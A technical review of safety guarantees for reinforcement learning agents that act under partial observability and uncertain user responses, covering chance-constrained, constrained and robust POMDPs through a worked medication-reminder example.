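# Safety guarantees for reinforcement learning agents when user responses are uncertain

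## What a guarantee promises, and how the user enters it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards which actions to take. Some agents affect the world through a person's responses. For example, a reminder service sends a message, and the patient may or may not take the pill. A dialogue system asks a question, and the caller may answer it, mishear it or hang up. The agent controls its message but not the response, and it usually observes only part of the response.

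A safety guarantee for such an agent is a proof that it will always avoid some bad event, called a violation, or will avoid it with at least a stated probability. The proof always rests on assumptions about the user, and two guarantees that sound alike can rest on very different ones. Researchers in reinforcement learning, formal verification, control theory and optimisation have worked on these guarantees. Most of this work starts from the same mathematical model, in which the agent cannot observe everything that matters.

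### States, signals and beliefs

That model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, builds it from six parts:

- S, the states the world can be in;
- A, the actions open to the agent;
- Ω, the observations the agent can receive;
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to s′;
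- R(s, a, s′), the reward for that step.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. At each step the agent acts, the state changes according to the probabilities in T, and the agent receives a reward and an observation drawn according to the probabilities in O. The agent usually aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

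A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it has seen so far. The past matters because different states can look the same. Spaan gives the example of two indistinguishable states in which the agent receives a reward for moving to the other state and a penalty for staying, but needs a different action to move from each. An agent without memory does best by choosing at random, which gives an average reward of zero. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two actions and is penalized at most once, on the first step.

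Storing the whole past would work, but the record grows without limit. The usual replacement is a belief: a probability for each state, which the agent revises after every action and observation. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain that a correctly computed belief contains everything in the past that could help the agent choose. The revision follows Bayes' rule:

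b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o; b, a)

The sum gives the probability of each new state, given the old belief b and the action a. The factor O then gives more weight to states that make the actual observation likely. Dividing by the overall probability of that observation makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

One of Spaan's illustrative sensors is correct 80% of the time. Suppose it reports whether a user is attentive or distracted, and the agent initially gives each state a probability of 0.5. If the user's state never changes, one reading of "attentive" raises the agent's belief that the user is attentive to 0.8, and a second raises it to about 0.94. If the user instead switches state with probability 0.1 between readings, the prediction step lowers the belief from 0.8 to 0.74 before the second reading, which then raises it to only about 0.92. The possibility of change leaves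 the agent less certain of the user's state, even when it knows the exact probability of a change.

All of this needs T and O as inputs. Kaelbling and colleagues define their problem as planning with "a complete and correct model" of the world. An engineer can measure a sensor's error rate on a bench. When the environment includes a person, T must also include the probability of each thing the person might do, and if those probabilities are wrong, the formula still returns a well-formed belief.

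### Where the person goes

In a POMDP, the user is part of the environment. The hidden state includes anything about the user that affects what happens next, such as intent, attention or type. The transition function T contains the assumed probabilities of each user response, given the user's state and the agent's action, and these probabilities make up the user model. The observation function O describes how much of the user's state and response the agent's sensors pick up.

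A family of systems that prompt people with dementia through household tasks models the user unusually explicitly. One of them, COACH, tracks hand-washing with computer vision and prompts the person only when needed. *Relational Approach to Knowledge Engineering for POMDP-based Assistance Systems* (Grześ, Hoey and colleagues, 2012) describes how to build such models. It splits the hidden state into the state of the task, the person's current abilities, and what the person has just done. In its tea-making example, opening the box of teabags requires the ability to recall that the teabags are inside and the ability to perceive that a closed box can be opened. For each ability, the system has a prompt that makes the person more likely to regain it. Each prompt also carries a penalty, because the designers want the person to manage alone as far as possible.

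They also assume that a perfectly able person always completes the step, so all the uncertainty about behaviour comes from the person's abilities. They make this claim about people for convenience, and any guarantee computed from the model would depend on it.

Other designs treat different aspects of the user as hidden. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, describes one model that represents the person's state of mind with a single variable for trust. In the dialogue systems that Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy (2012) discuss in *Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement*, the hidden state is what the caller wants, and the signal is the imperfect output of a speech recogniser. A question from the system may itself change what the caller wants. Of two recent papers on conversational agents, *IntentRL* (2026) fixes the user's intent for the whole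 dialogue, while *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) lets it change at each turn, for instance when the user revises a request. The sensor example suggests that an agent built on a fixed intent would become overconfident in its belief about a user whose intent drifts.

### A medication reminder

Agents that prompt people to take medicine already exist. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* reports on REINFORCE, a trial in which a reinforcement-learning system chose patients' daily text messages from a stock of 128. The reward was the fraction of the day's doses taken, scored from 0 to 1 using data from electronic pill bottles. Missed doses lower this score, but because it stops at 1, it gives the agent no reason to avoid an extra dose, so any requirement about extra doses has to be specified separately from the reward.

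Extra doses are a common medication error. *Therapeutic errors involving diabetes medications reported to United States poison centers* found that in 29.1% of the errors reported between 2000 and 2021, someone inadvertently took or gave the medicine twice. For medicines of all kinds, the *2013 Annual Report of the American Association of Poison Control Centers* puts the share at 28.2%, the largest of any scenario. Both figures count only reported errors, and neither shows how often a reminder played a part.

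Consider, then, an agent that reminds a person to take a pill. A prompt helps when the person has forgotten. Now and then it does harm, because the person has already taken the pill, does not remember, and takes another. The example uses invented numbers:

- Averaged over all users, a prompt leads to a double dose with probability 0.004.
- Nine users in ten are careful, with a probability of 0.001 per prompt. One in ten is careless, with a probability of 0.031. (The average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.031 = 0.004.)
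- The agent cannot see which kind of user it has.
- The chance of any double dose over the whole course of treatment must not exceed 5%.

The basic example also assumes that a user stays careful or careless throughout, that for a given kind of user the response to one prompt does not affect the response to the next, and that double doses happen only after prompts. Real users may break any of these assumptions.

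### Four things the agent may not know

Even with a user known to be careful, the agent cannot predict which prompt will go wrong, only that about one in a thousand will. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) compares this kind of uncertainty to a car that never reaches quite the same speed twice under the same push on the accelerator. More data would not remove it, because it comes from chance with known odds. A probability distribution describes it completely, and T can include that distribution.

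By contrast, the user's type, careless or not, is already fixed, and the agent just doesn't know it. The agent does know that there is a one in ten chance the user is careless, so the type can go into the hidden state and the belief can track it. Evidence then reduces the uncertainty. *Not all users are the same* (2021), a paper on explaining a system's decisions to its users, treats the type as a hidden state that never changes. It also points out that a policy may withhold an explanation on purpose, because the user's reaction to its absence can reveal the type. Kaelbling and colleagues make the general point that a POMDP does not distinguish between acting to change the world and acting to learn about it, since every action does some of both. This is slightly alarming for a medication reminder, because the event that reveals the most about a user's type is a double dose.

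A hidden type also makes the responses to successive prompts dependent on one another. A double dose on Monday makes it more likely that the user is the careless type, which raises the estimated risk of Tuesday's prompt. If each prompt were an independent draw at 0.004, Monday's double dose would not change that estimate. The average of 0.004 is correct for the first prompt to a new user, but it is not always enough to calculate the risk of a whole course.

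The response probabilities in the user model may also be uncertain. The 0.031, for example, perhaps came from a small study. Badings and colleagues list the responses of human operators among the things whose likelihood "may only be an estimate from data", and they warn that the best policy is usually very sensitive to small changes in such numbers. Not knowing these probabilities is called model uncertainty, and there are two ways to treat it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues put a probability distribution over the possible models and add the unknown model to the hidden state, so that the agent keeps a belief about the model as well as about the user. Where nobody can defend such a distribution, the alternative is to take a set of candidate models and find a policy that does as well as possible on the worst of them. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, study this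 for a finite set of models, such as one gets when experts disagree. They prove that the identity of the true model can go into the hidden state here too, but an adversary picks the starting belief.

So a hidden type and an unknown probability are more alike than they look. They differ in whether anyone can put odds on the possibilities. Without the figure of one in ten, the user's type in the medication example would become model uncertainty.

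Finally, the probabilities may change over time. If the odds of the change are known, as with the user who switched between attentive and distracted, they go into T and the theory still applies. A probability that changes in a way nobody has described is harder to handle. In *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) use a delivery drone to distinguish static from dynamic uncertainty. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, which is static uncertainty. Wind pushes it off course with a probability that keeps changing, which is dynamic uncertainty. Earlier work had shown that, under certain conditions, the two assumptions lead to the same worst-case value for an agent that sees the full state. Bovy and colleagues show that when part of the state is hidden, the best achievable value can depend on which assumption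 is made. An agent never sees a user's full state, so anyone who offers a guarantee about users has to say which kind of uncertainty they assume.

Badings and colleagues note that Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for turning observed frequencies into error margins, requires independent samples from one fixed distribution, so it does not apply if the process behind the data shifts. This is a concern for medication reminders. In the simulations of *The Potential Impact of Intelligent Systems for Mobile Health Self-Management Support*, a patient's reasons for missing doses could change during treatment, and too many messages could cause burnout, in which case the agent itself causes the change.

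### The forms a guarantee can take

Here π denotes the policy and M the full model, including the user model. A run is one complete sequence of states and actions, and it is safe if it contains no violation. The main forms of guarantee differ in what they quantify over.

| Form | Formula | For the medication reminder |
|---|---|---|
| On average | E(number of violations; π, M) ≤ c | On average at most c double doses per course |
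| With probability at least 1 − δ | Pr(safe; π, M) ≥ 1 − δ | At least a 95% chance of a course without a double dose |
| For every model in a set U | for all M in U: Pr(safe; π, M) ≥ 1 − δ | The same 95%, for any response probabilities in a stated range |
| Almost surely | Pr(safe; π, M) = 1 | A double dose has probability zero |
| Surely | every run possible under π and M is safe | No possible sequence of responses contains a double dose |

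A guarantee can limit the average number of double doses per course or the probability that a course contains any. The second form, as a requirement on the policy, is called a chance constraint. If the average is at most 0.05, the probability is also at most 0.05, because every course with a double dose adds at least one to the count. But a probability of 0.05 does not keep the average to 0.05. If 5% of courses contain ten double doses each and the rest contain none, the average is 0.5. Penalising the agent for each double dose and letting it maximise expected reward guarantees neither limit, because the agent will accept double doses whenever the reward for the doses it rescues exceeds the penalty.

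If the model includes a hidden user type, Pr averages over types as well as over chance responses. A 95% guarantee can then hold for the population while careless users run a much higher risk. One can instead require Pr(safe; π, M, type) ≥ 1 − δ for each type separately. The 5% limit in the example permits either reading, and choosing between them means deciding whom the guarantee should protect, which can't be settled mathematically.

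In the third form, U is the uncertainty set, and the claim is that one policy works for every model in U. The order of the quantifiers matters, because the claim that every model has some policy that works is much weaker and of little use to an agent that cannot tell which model is true. If the probabilities can change at every step, the policy has to work for every way of picking a model at each step. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) set the problem up this way in *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, with an environment that chooses new transition probabilities after seeing each action. They also define a form between the second and the fourth, called limit-sure, in which for every ε above zero some policy is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, though perhaps no single policy reaches 1.

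"Almost surely" and "surely" differ for promises that something will eventually happen. If a user confirms each daily message with probability one half, independently of the other days, then over an endless series of days the user confirms at some point with probability 1, but a run in which the user never confirms is still possible. The two guarantees are equivalent when they promise that no double dose will occur. Latha and colleagues count a run as possible if every finite beginning of it has positive probability. If a possible run contains a double dose, its beginning up to that moment has positive probability, so Pr(safe) is below 1. Checking either guarantee against double doses therefore requires knowing which responses are possible, but not how likely they are. This makes the assumption about the user easier to defend, but a response with probability one in a million counts as much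 as one with probability one half.

A guarantee based on data includes a second probability. Badings and colleagues describe methods that estimate the transition probabilities from samples, add error margins, and obtain a result that holds with confidence 1 − β. The full guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − β, Pr(safe; π, M) ≥ 1 − δ. Here β is the risk that the sample was misleading, and δ is the risk that remains for the user even if it was not. A larger sample reduces β or narrows the margins, but it does not change the randomness in the user's response.

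### Promises about actions and promises about outcomes

"The agent never sends more than one prompt a day" and "the user never takes a double dose" are formally the same kind of guarantee, since each defines a set of safe runs, and runs contain both states and actions. The agent can enforce the first with a counter, and no user response can break it, so it holds surely for every user model. The second depends on what the user does, so its proof needs some assumption about the user.

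A limit on actions can still contribute to a guarantee on outcomes. If the agent sends at most one prompt a day, the number of prompts in a course is bounded, and combining this with a bound on the risk of each prompt gives a bound on the risk of the course. Bounding the risk of each prompt requires a user model. Without one, the limit of one prompt a day guarantees nothing about double doses, even if the agent always obeys it.

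Some promises about the agent's conduct also depend on the hidden state. One example is "The agent never prompts a user who has already taken the pill", since the agent cannot check whether the user has taken it. The agent can enforce "never prompts after the bottle has registered an opening today". The two rules can differ when the user takes a pill from another container, when the sensor misses an opening, or in any other case that O describes. Showing that the enforceable rule achieves the one people want therefore requires a claim about the sensor and about how the user handles the bottle.

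A promise about outcomes must also specify which events the agent is responsible for. Some people take a second dose without a reminder, and an agent cannot stop them by never sending prompts. The medication example avoids this problem by assuming that double doses follow only from prompts. Under that assumption, an agent that never sends a prompt meets every form of guarantee in the table, but it also helps no one remember a forgotten dose. The requirement on double doses therefore has to be paired with a reward for the doses that the agent helps people remember.

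## Bounding the probability of a violation under one model of the user

In the medication example, even a careful user takes a double dose after one prompt in a thousand, so an agent that had to rule out double doses could never send a prompt. The same problem arises whenever every useful action carries some chance of a harmful response, which is nearly always the case with people. A chance constraint instead lets the agent do as much good as it can while keeping the probability of a violation tolerable. *Risk-Bounded Dynamic Scheduling of Temporal Plans*, a doctoral thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on scheduling tasks of uncertain length, similarly argues that complete success may be impossible to guarantee, but that accepting a maximum probability of failure allows plans that are "sufficiently safe".

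Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each double dose, instead of bounding the probability of one, can make the policy very sensitive to the size of the penalty. Suppose that each prompt rescues 0.2 forgotten doses on average, that a rescued dose is worth 1, and that every user has the average risk of 0.004 double doses per prompt. The expected benefit of a prompt then equals its expected penalty when the penalty per double dose is 50. At a penalty of 49, the best policy prompts every day for as long as treatment lasts, which over a year gives a 77% chance of at least one double dose. At 51, the best policy never prompts. *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* (Khonji, Jasour and Williams, 2019) cites earlier work in which policies were also over-sensitive to the exact penalty and were either too risky or too conservative.

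A chance constraint replaces the penalty with a maximum probability of violation, a number that a doctor or regulator can discuss directly. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) points out that industries such as aviation and finance often already state their requirements as target failure probabilities.

### Maximum reward within a stated risk

A chance-constrained POMDP is a POMDP with two additions: a set of violations, and a limit δ on the probability that any of them occurs. The task is to find the policy π that solves

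maximise E(total reward; π, b₀) subject to Pr(a violation at any step; π, b₀) ≤ δ

where b₀ is the agent's belief at the start. Researchers call the probability on the right the execution risk of the policy. It combines every source of chance in the model, including the user's hidden state, the user's responses and the errors of the sensors.

Much of this research concerns vehicles, and some of it treats other people as a source of risk. *Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles*, another MIT thesis, models one vehicle that the planner controls and several that it does not. Each of the other vehicles can choose from a set of manoeuvres. The limit applies to the probability that the controlled vehicle breaks a safety rule.

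Under Khonji and colleagues' definition, the agent can take no further action after a violation. This suits a vehicle that has crashed, but a course of medicine usually continues after a double dose. The constraint then does nothing to prevent another, because the run already counts as a violation. A designer who cares about repeated double doses has to add a separate requirement.

### How a plan spends its risk budget

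Adding up the risks of the separate steps overstates the execution risk, because a run with two violations counts twice. The exact calculation uses the probability of staying safe. A run is safe if it has no violation now and none later. Let r(b) be the probability, under belief b, of a violation at the present step. Then

1 − risk(b) = (1 − r(b)) × Σₒ Pr(o; b̄, a) × (1 − risk(bₒ))

where a is the action that the policy chooses, the sum runs over the possible observations o, and bₒ is the belief that follows from each. Since the probabilities of the observations add up to 1, this rearranges to

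risk(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) × Σₒ Pr(o; b̄, a) × risk(bₒ)

The risk of a policy is the risk now, plus the chance of being safe now times the expected later risk. At the last step only the risk now remains, so the calculation can start there and work backwards. *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (Alyassi and Khonji, 2023) proves the formula line by line for an agent that sees the full state. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) derived execution risk for POMDPs in the paper that introduced the RAO* planning algorithm.

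The safe belief b̄ assigns zero probability to every violating state and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1. The later beliefs bₒ come from updating b̄ in the usual way. The calculation uses b̄ because later risk matters only in runs that have been safe so far, whether or not the agent observed that they were safe.

Suppose again that every user has a risk of 0.004 per prompt. The risk from two prompts is 0.004 + 0.996 × 0.004 = 0.007984, slightly less than twice the risk from one. In general, the risk from n prompts is 1 − 0.996ⁿ, which is 4.7% for 12 prompts and 5.1% for 13. The agent can therefore send at most 12 prompts under the 5% limit.

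The same formula gives the risk still allowed after each step. If the limit is δ and the current step carries a risk of r, then the average later risk in the runs that are still safe must not exceed (δ − r) ÷ (1 − r). The allowed risk starts at 5% and falls to 4.6% after one safe prompt, 2.7% after six and 0.32% after twelve. A thirteenth prompt would carry a risk of 0.4%, which is more than the 0.32% allowed, so the agent cannot send any more prompts for the rest of the course.

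Staying silent uses none of the budget, because in this example only prompts lead to double doses. In a 30-day course, the agent does best to save its 12 prompts for the days when the person is most likely to have forgotten. The thesis on scheduling gives some idea of the benefit. Its method of moving risk between tasks solved 10% more of the benchmark problems than dividing the risk equally. Khonji and colleagues warn that the actions with the highest reward may use up the whole budget before the plan ends. They therefore let a plan stop early, which makes sense if the agent has a safe action to fall back on. Their example is an underwater glider that can float to the surface for collection.

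Zhitnikov and Indelman (2022), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, object that a chance constraint becomes harder to meet as the plan gets longer, until perhaps no policy can meet it. This seems more a consequence of promising something about a whole course than a defect. But a limit of 5% has no clear meaning until someone says how long the course lasts.

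### Searching for the best policy

Finding the best policy is harder than checking a given one. RAO* builds a tree of the beliefs that the agent might reach, and uses estimates of future reward to decide which branches to explore. It also computes a lower bound on each branch's risk, and discards the branch if that bound exceeds the limit. Santana and colleagues demonstrated the algorithm on restoring a power supply and on autonomous science agents. *Vulcan* (2018), which describes a competing algorithm, notes that good estimates are hard to devise when the environment is not well known, and a new user is such an environment.

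The risk test removes only branches that are certain to break the limit. As Zhitnikov and Indelman point out, an action that passes the test may still be too risky, so the planner has to check it in full. Stopping the search early can therefore give an unsafe plan. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) gives an example in which the search ends before exploring one branch and so counts that branch's risk as zero. The algorithm it proposes instead starts from a risk of 1 and lowers this figure only as it finds enough safe paths.

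Santana and colleagues describe the plans that RAO* finds as optimal, but *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) states that they are not always optimal and that RAO* gives no bound on how far they fall short. Khonji and colleagues, who include one of the inventors of RAO*, add that RAO* can report that no solution exists when there is one. These faults matter less for a safety guarantee than an underestimate of risk, because a plan can be far from optimal and still stay within its risk limit.

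### Whom the limit protects

So far every user has had the same risk. Now suppose 0.004 is the average risk over careful and careless users, as in the original example. The agent learns nothing about each user's type and sends everyone 12 prompts.

| | Chance of at least one double dose in 12 prompts |
|---|---|
| Every user at 0.004 | 4.7% |
| Careful user (0.001) | 1.2% |
| Careless user (0.031) | 31% |
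| Average over the two types | 4.2% |

The risk for the population is lower than when all users were alike, although the average risk of a first prompt is the same. Runs with careless users are more likely to have a violation, so careless users make up a shrinking share of the runs that are still safe. In the safe belief, the probability that the user is careless falls from 10% before the first prompt to 7.4% before the twelfth, and the risk of the next prompt falls from 0.004 to 0.0032. The 5% limit now allows 14 prompts, two more than before. Over 14 prompts, the probability of a violation with a careless user is 36%.

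As an extreme case, suppose that one user in 250 takes a double dose after every prompt and the others never do. The average risk of a first prompt is again 0.004. But the risk over the population stays at 0.4% however many prompts the agent sends, so the policy never exceeds the 5% limit, even though everyone in the vulnerable group is harmed.

A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation averaged over a group of users. Here the average is over the whole population, so the 4.2% figure is correct for a user drawn at random. It would mislead a careless patient who took it as their own risk.

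The alternative is to require a risk of at most 5% for each type of user. A careless user's risk is 3.1% after one prompt and 6.1% after two, so an agent that cannot tell the types apart must stop after one prompt for everyone, although a user known to be careful could receive 51. This protects the careless minority, but the other users lose most of their reminders unless the agent can learn each user's type.

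### Limits on expected cost, and what goes wrong with them

Many researchers use a constrained POMDP, which limits an expected cost instead of a probability. Each action in each state has a cost, and the expected total from the starting belief must not exceed a limit ĉ. If each double dose has a cost of 1, 12 prompts have an expected cost of 12 × 0.004 = 0.048, whether or not the users differ. With ĉ = 0.05, the agent can send 12 prompts in either population.

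A limit on the probability of a violation is closely related to a limit on expected cost. If a run ends at its first violation, and that violation has a cost of 1, the expected cost equals the probability of a violation. Khonji and colleagues prove that one can rewrite any chance-constrained POMDP of the kind they study as a constrained POMDP, which limits expected cost. The problems with expected-cost limits are therefore relevant here.

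*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must drive through one of two tunnels in a cave. Driving over rocks damages the wheels and has a cost of 10, and the limit on expected cost is 5. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, while Tunnel B has no rocks. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. If it reports rocks in Tunnel A, the probability that the tunnel is rocky rises to 0.8, and the expected cost of driving through it becomes 8. If it reports no rocks, the expected cost is 2.

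The proof uses a simplified version with slightly different costs. A poster from JPL, the NASA laboratory where two of the paper's authors work, shows the figures for each choice:

| Situation | Choice | Reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Head for A and take a reading | 0 | 0 |
| Start | Take B | 10 | 5 |
| A looks rocky | Take A | 12 | 8 |
| A looks rocky | Take B | 0 | 5 |
| A looks clear | Take A | 12 | 2 |
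| A looks clear | Take B | 0 | 5 |

The two readings are equally likely. A policy that heads for A and goes through it whatever the reading has an expected reward of 12 and an expected cost of (8 + 2) ÷ 2 = 5. This cost is within the limit, and every other policy has a lower expected reward. In half the runs, however, the rover sees that A looks rocky and goes in anyway, at an expected cost of 8, although it could take B at a cost of 5. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". A better algorithm would not remove it, because it follows from how the problem is posed.

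Solving the problem again after the reading does not help either. If the rover replans when A looks rocky, with the limit still at 5, it switches to B and earns nothing. Its average reward is then (0 + 12) ÷ 2 = 6, less than the 10 it would have earned by taking B at the start. The original plan was best only because it had the rover break the limit in half of the cases.

The repair that Ho and colleagues propose is to apply the limit at every point the agent might reach, in addition to the start. After each step,

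remaining limit = (previous limit − expected cost of the step) ÷ γ

where γ is the discount factor, which is 1 in this example. From every later belief, the policy's expected cost must stay within the remaining limit. Heading for A costs nothing, so the remaining limit is still 5, and going through A when it looks rocky is no longer allowed. The best policy is now to take B at once, for a reward of 10 instead of 12. Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy meets these stricter limits, then some best policy involves no random choices, which is not true of constrained POMDPs in general. In their benchmark problems, the undesirable behaviour was common among ordinary constrained policies. Policies computed with the recursive limits avoided it and earned competitive rewards.

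The medication agent can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a questionnaire on the first day reveals each user's type with certainty, and the course lasts 12 days. If every prompt has some value and the 5% limit applies only at the start, the best policy still sends 12 prompts to everyone, because the population risk is 4.2%. Even after the questionnaire identifies a user as careless, with a 31% risk, the agent keeps prompting that user because careful users lower the average risk. If the 5% limit applies again after the questionnaire, careless users get only one prompt, while careful users still get all 12.

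Zhitnikov and Indelman credit RAO* with partly fixing this, since it enforces the chance constraint from every belief at which the agent still has an action to take. They show the remaining gap with a one-step example that requires at least a 70% chance of safety. Three equally likely observations lead to beliefs in which the chance of being safe is 10%, 100% and 100%. The average is exactly 70%, so the action passes, even though the chance of a violation after the first observation is 90%. Their own constraint limits the probability that the agent's sequence of beliefs includes one that is not safe enough.

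All of these repairs depend on what the agent observes. The rover can avoid tunnel A only when its sensor reports rocks, and even when A looks clear, there is a 20% chance of damage. A reminder agent without the questionnaire may never observe anything that distinguishes careless users from careful ones. Applying the limit at every belief then changes little for the careless user, because each belief averages over both types.

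### Learning to estimate the risk

Computing exact execution risks is infeasible when there are too many possible beliefs to list. ConstrainedZero, a method by Moss and colleagues, trains a neural network to estimate them. It extends the AlphaZero family of algorithms, which are best known for playing board games and combine a neural network with a search through possible futures.

In each round of training, the program simulates many runs, using its current network to choose actions. For every belief along a run, it records whether a violation happened at that point or later. It then adjusts the network to predict this outcome from the belief, along with the future reward and the action the search favoured. The next round uses the updated network.

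To choose an action, the agent searches a tree of possible futures. For each action, the search combines the immediate risk p with the network's estimate p′ of the later risk, as p + (1 − p)p′. It averages the results over many simulated continuations and prefers actions with high reward among those whose estimated risk is below a threshold. The threshold starts at the designer's limit. A fixed threshold might rule out every action, so the method adjusts it during the search with adaptive conformal inference, a statistical technique for keeping prediction intervals valid on data that may change over time.

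Moss and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a standard navigation problem, an aircraft collision avoidance system and the management of underground CO₂ storage. They report that it could reach a target level of safety without anyone tuning the balance between rewards and penalties. This is an advantage over the penalty of 49 or 51 in the reminder example. The method also extends chance constraints to problems that RAO* was not built for, since RAO* needs separate, countable states and observations.

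Such a result is not a proven guarantee. The network's estimate can be wrong, particularly for beliefs that were rare in training, and the method does not bound the error for the policy that finally runs. The network also receives only the mean and spread of the belief, which two different beliefs can share. The formula p + (1 − p)p′ assumes that present and later violations are independent, which is false when the user has a hidden type. Applying it to each of the 12 prompts would give a population risk of 4.7%, when the exact figure is 4.2%. Here the formula overstates the risk, but it would understate it if one violation made another less likely. The method can also discount the later risk, which lowers the estimate. The conformal technique provides a property of prediction intervals, not a proof that the agent's execution risk is below the designer's limit. Once the threshold moves, an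 action can pass the search without meeting that limit.

### When the response probabilities are unknown

Every calculation so far assumes that the 0.004 is correct. If the true figure were 0.005, the risk over the 12 prompts would be 5.8%, which is above the limit. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, September 2026) addresses this problem for an agent that has to learn the transition probabilities from samples.

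The constraint limits the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds a budget d. The method first samples outcomes for each state and action. It uses the observed frequencies to form a confidence set, which contains all the transition probabilities that fit the samples reasonably well. It then fills in a table of violation probabilities for each combination of state, time and remaining budget, working backwards from the end of the run. At each step it uses the transition probabilities in the confidence set that make a violation most likely. It also rounds costs up and the budget down so that rounding errors cannot hide a violation.

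The result is an upper bound on a policy's violation probability, which Lu and Yi call a Bellman distributional certificate. With high probability over the samples, the bounds hold simultaneously for every policy in the class under study, so the agent can choose its policy after seeing the data without invalidating the certificate. If no policy passes, the method returns "UNRESOLVED". ConstrainedZero adjusts its threshold to avoid this outcome, but a method that offers a guarantee should return it when the data do not support any policy.

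Lu and Yi tested the certificate on a simulated electricity grid with 14 nodes and a battery, where the chance of excessive overload had to stay below 15%. With 1,500 samples for each state and action, the method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000, it found the best permitted policy in all 60. They compared it with a method that limits the expected cost to 15% of d. By Markov's inequality, this limit keeps the probability of exceeding d below 15%, but it is stricter than necessary. The comparison method returned no policy at any tested sample size up to 10,000. Given the exact transition probabilities, it came within about 0.2% of the best reward, so the main drawback of the stricter limit in this test was that it required much more data.

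The certificate assumes that the agent sees the full state, which it needs to look up the right entry in the table. For a reminder service, that entry might depend on whether the user is careless, which the agent may not be able to observe. The sampling also requires independent draws of what happens after each action in each state. A simulator can supply these by restarting from any state, but nobody can put a patient repeatedly into the same state of forgetfulness to see how they respond. The theory also assumes a limited number of possible next states and a planner that can find a near-optimal certified policy, though Lu and Yi do not claim that such a planner would be fast.

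They also propose a method that learns from whole runs without estimating the transition probabilities. It too chooses actions from the full state, and it tests each policy on fresh runs before accepting it. For a single constraint, 95% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, the test requires about 74,000 runs, and a policy passes under a 5% limit only if violations occur in at most 4.5% of them. If every user had a risk of 0.004 per prompt, the plan with 12 prompts would probably fail, and one with 10 prompts, at 3.9%, would pass. The test only requires knowing whether each run contained a violation, so it would also work for an agent that cannot see the user's state. The certified probability would then be an average over the users who supplied the runs. If one user in ten were careless, a plan could pass even if the risk for careless users were more than 25%.

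## Guaranteeing behaviour for every user in a stated set

Whether a plan meets a limit on average risk depends on the mix of users, which the operator of a reminder service may not know. If half of the users are careless instead of one in ten, the population risk of the plan with 12 prompts rises from 4.2% to 16%, although no individual user has become more careless.

Robust optimisation does not rely on knowing how common each type of user is. The designer specifies a set of user models and guarantees only what holds for every model in it. There is a strong case for this when the environment includes a person, because nobody knows in advance how a new patient will respond to prompts. The claim "No user's risk exceeds 3.1% per prompt" requires far weaker assumptions than "one user in ten is careless, and the average risk is 0.4%", so it is more likely to be true. It is also easier to refute,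 because one kind of user with a higher risk is enough. If it is true, the limit applies to each user, including a careless patient.

A policy that works well under one model can fail under a similar one. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must cross a small grid without hitting an obstacle, which may be in any of three locations. The agent cannot see its own position, only whether there is an obstacle in its row. Each policy computed for a single obstacle location hits the obstacle at least once on average when the obstacle is in one of the other locations. A policy computed for all three locations has at most about a 2% chance of hitting the obstacle, wherever it is.

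### Judging a policy by its worst case

A robust POMDP has the states, actions, observations and rewards of an ordinary POMDP, but an uncertainty set U replaces the single transition function T. Uncertainty about the sensors can go into U as well, because one can rewrite an uncertain observation function as an uncertain transition function. The robust value of a policy is its expected reward under the least favourable model in U, and the task is to find the policy for which this is highest:

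maximise over π: min over M in U of E(total reward; π, M)

A robust chance constraint applies the same idea to violations. The largest violation probability over the set must stay within the limit:

max over M in U of Pr(a violation at any step; π, M) ≤ δ

In *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization*, Suilen, Jansen and colleagues (2020) study a closely related problem, in which one policy must meet its specification under every probability distribution in the set. Because a probability can take any value in an interval, their optimisation problem has infinitely many constraints but finitely many variables. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020) takes the same approach to expected costs for an agent that sees the full state, evaluating both the cost budget and the main objective in the worst case.

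The user model that gives the lowest reward can differ from the one that gives the highest risk. For example, medication reminders help least when a person hardly ever forgets, but they do the most harm to someone who often takes a second pill. A designer who assumes the worst case for both gets a minimum reward and a maximum risk that hold for every user in the set, although there may be no user with both. The safety guarantee only requires worst-case assumptions about violations, so the designer can keep the robust chance constraint and maximise the reward under a best estimate of the user. This makes the agent less conservative, but the minimum reward is no longer guaranteed.

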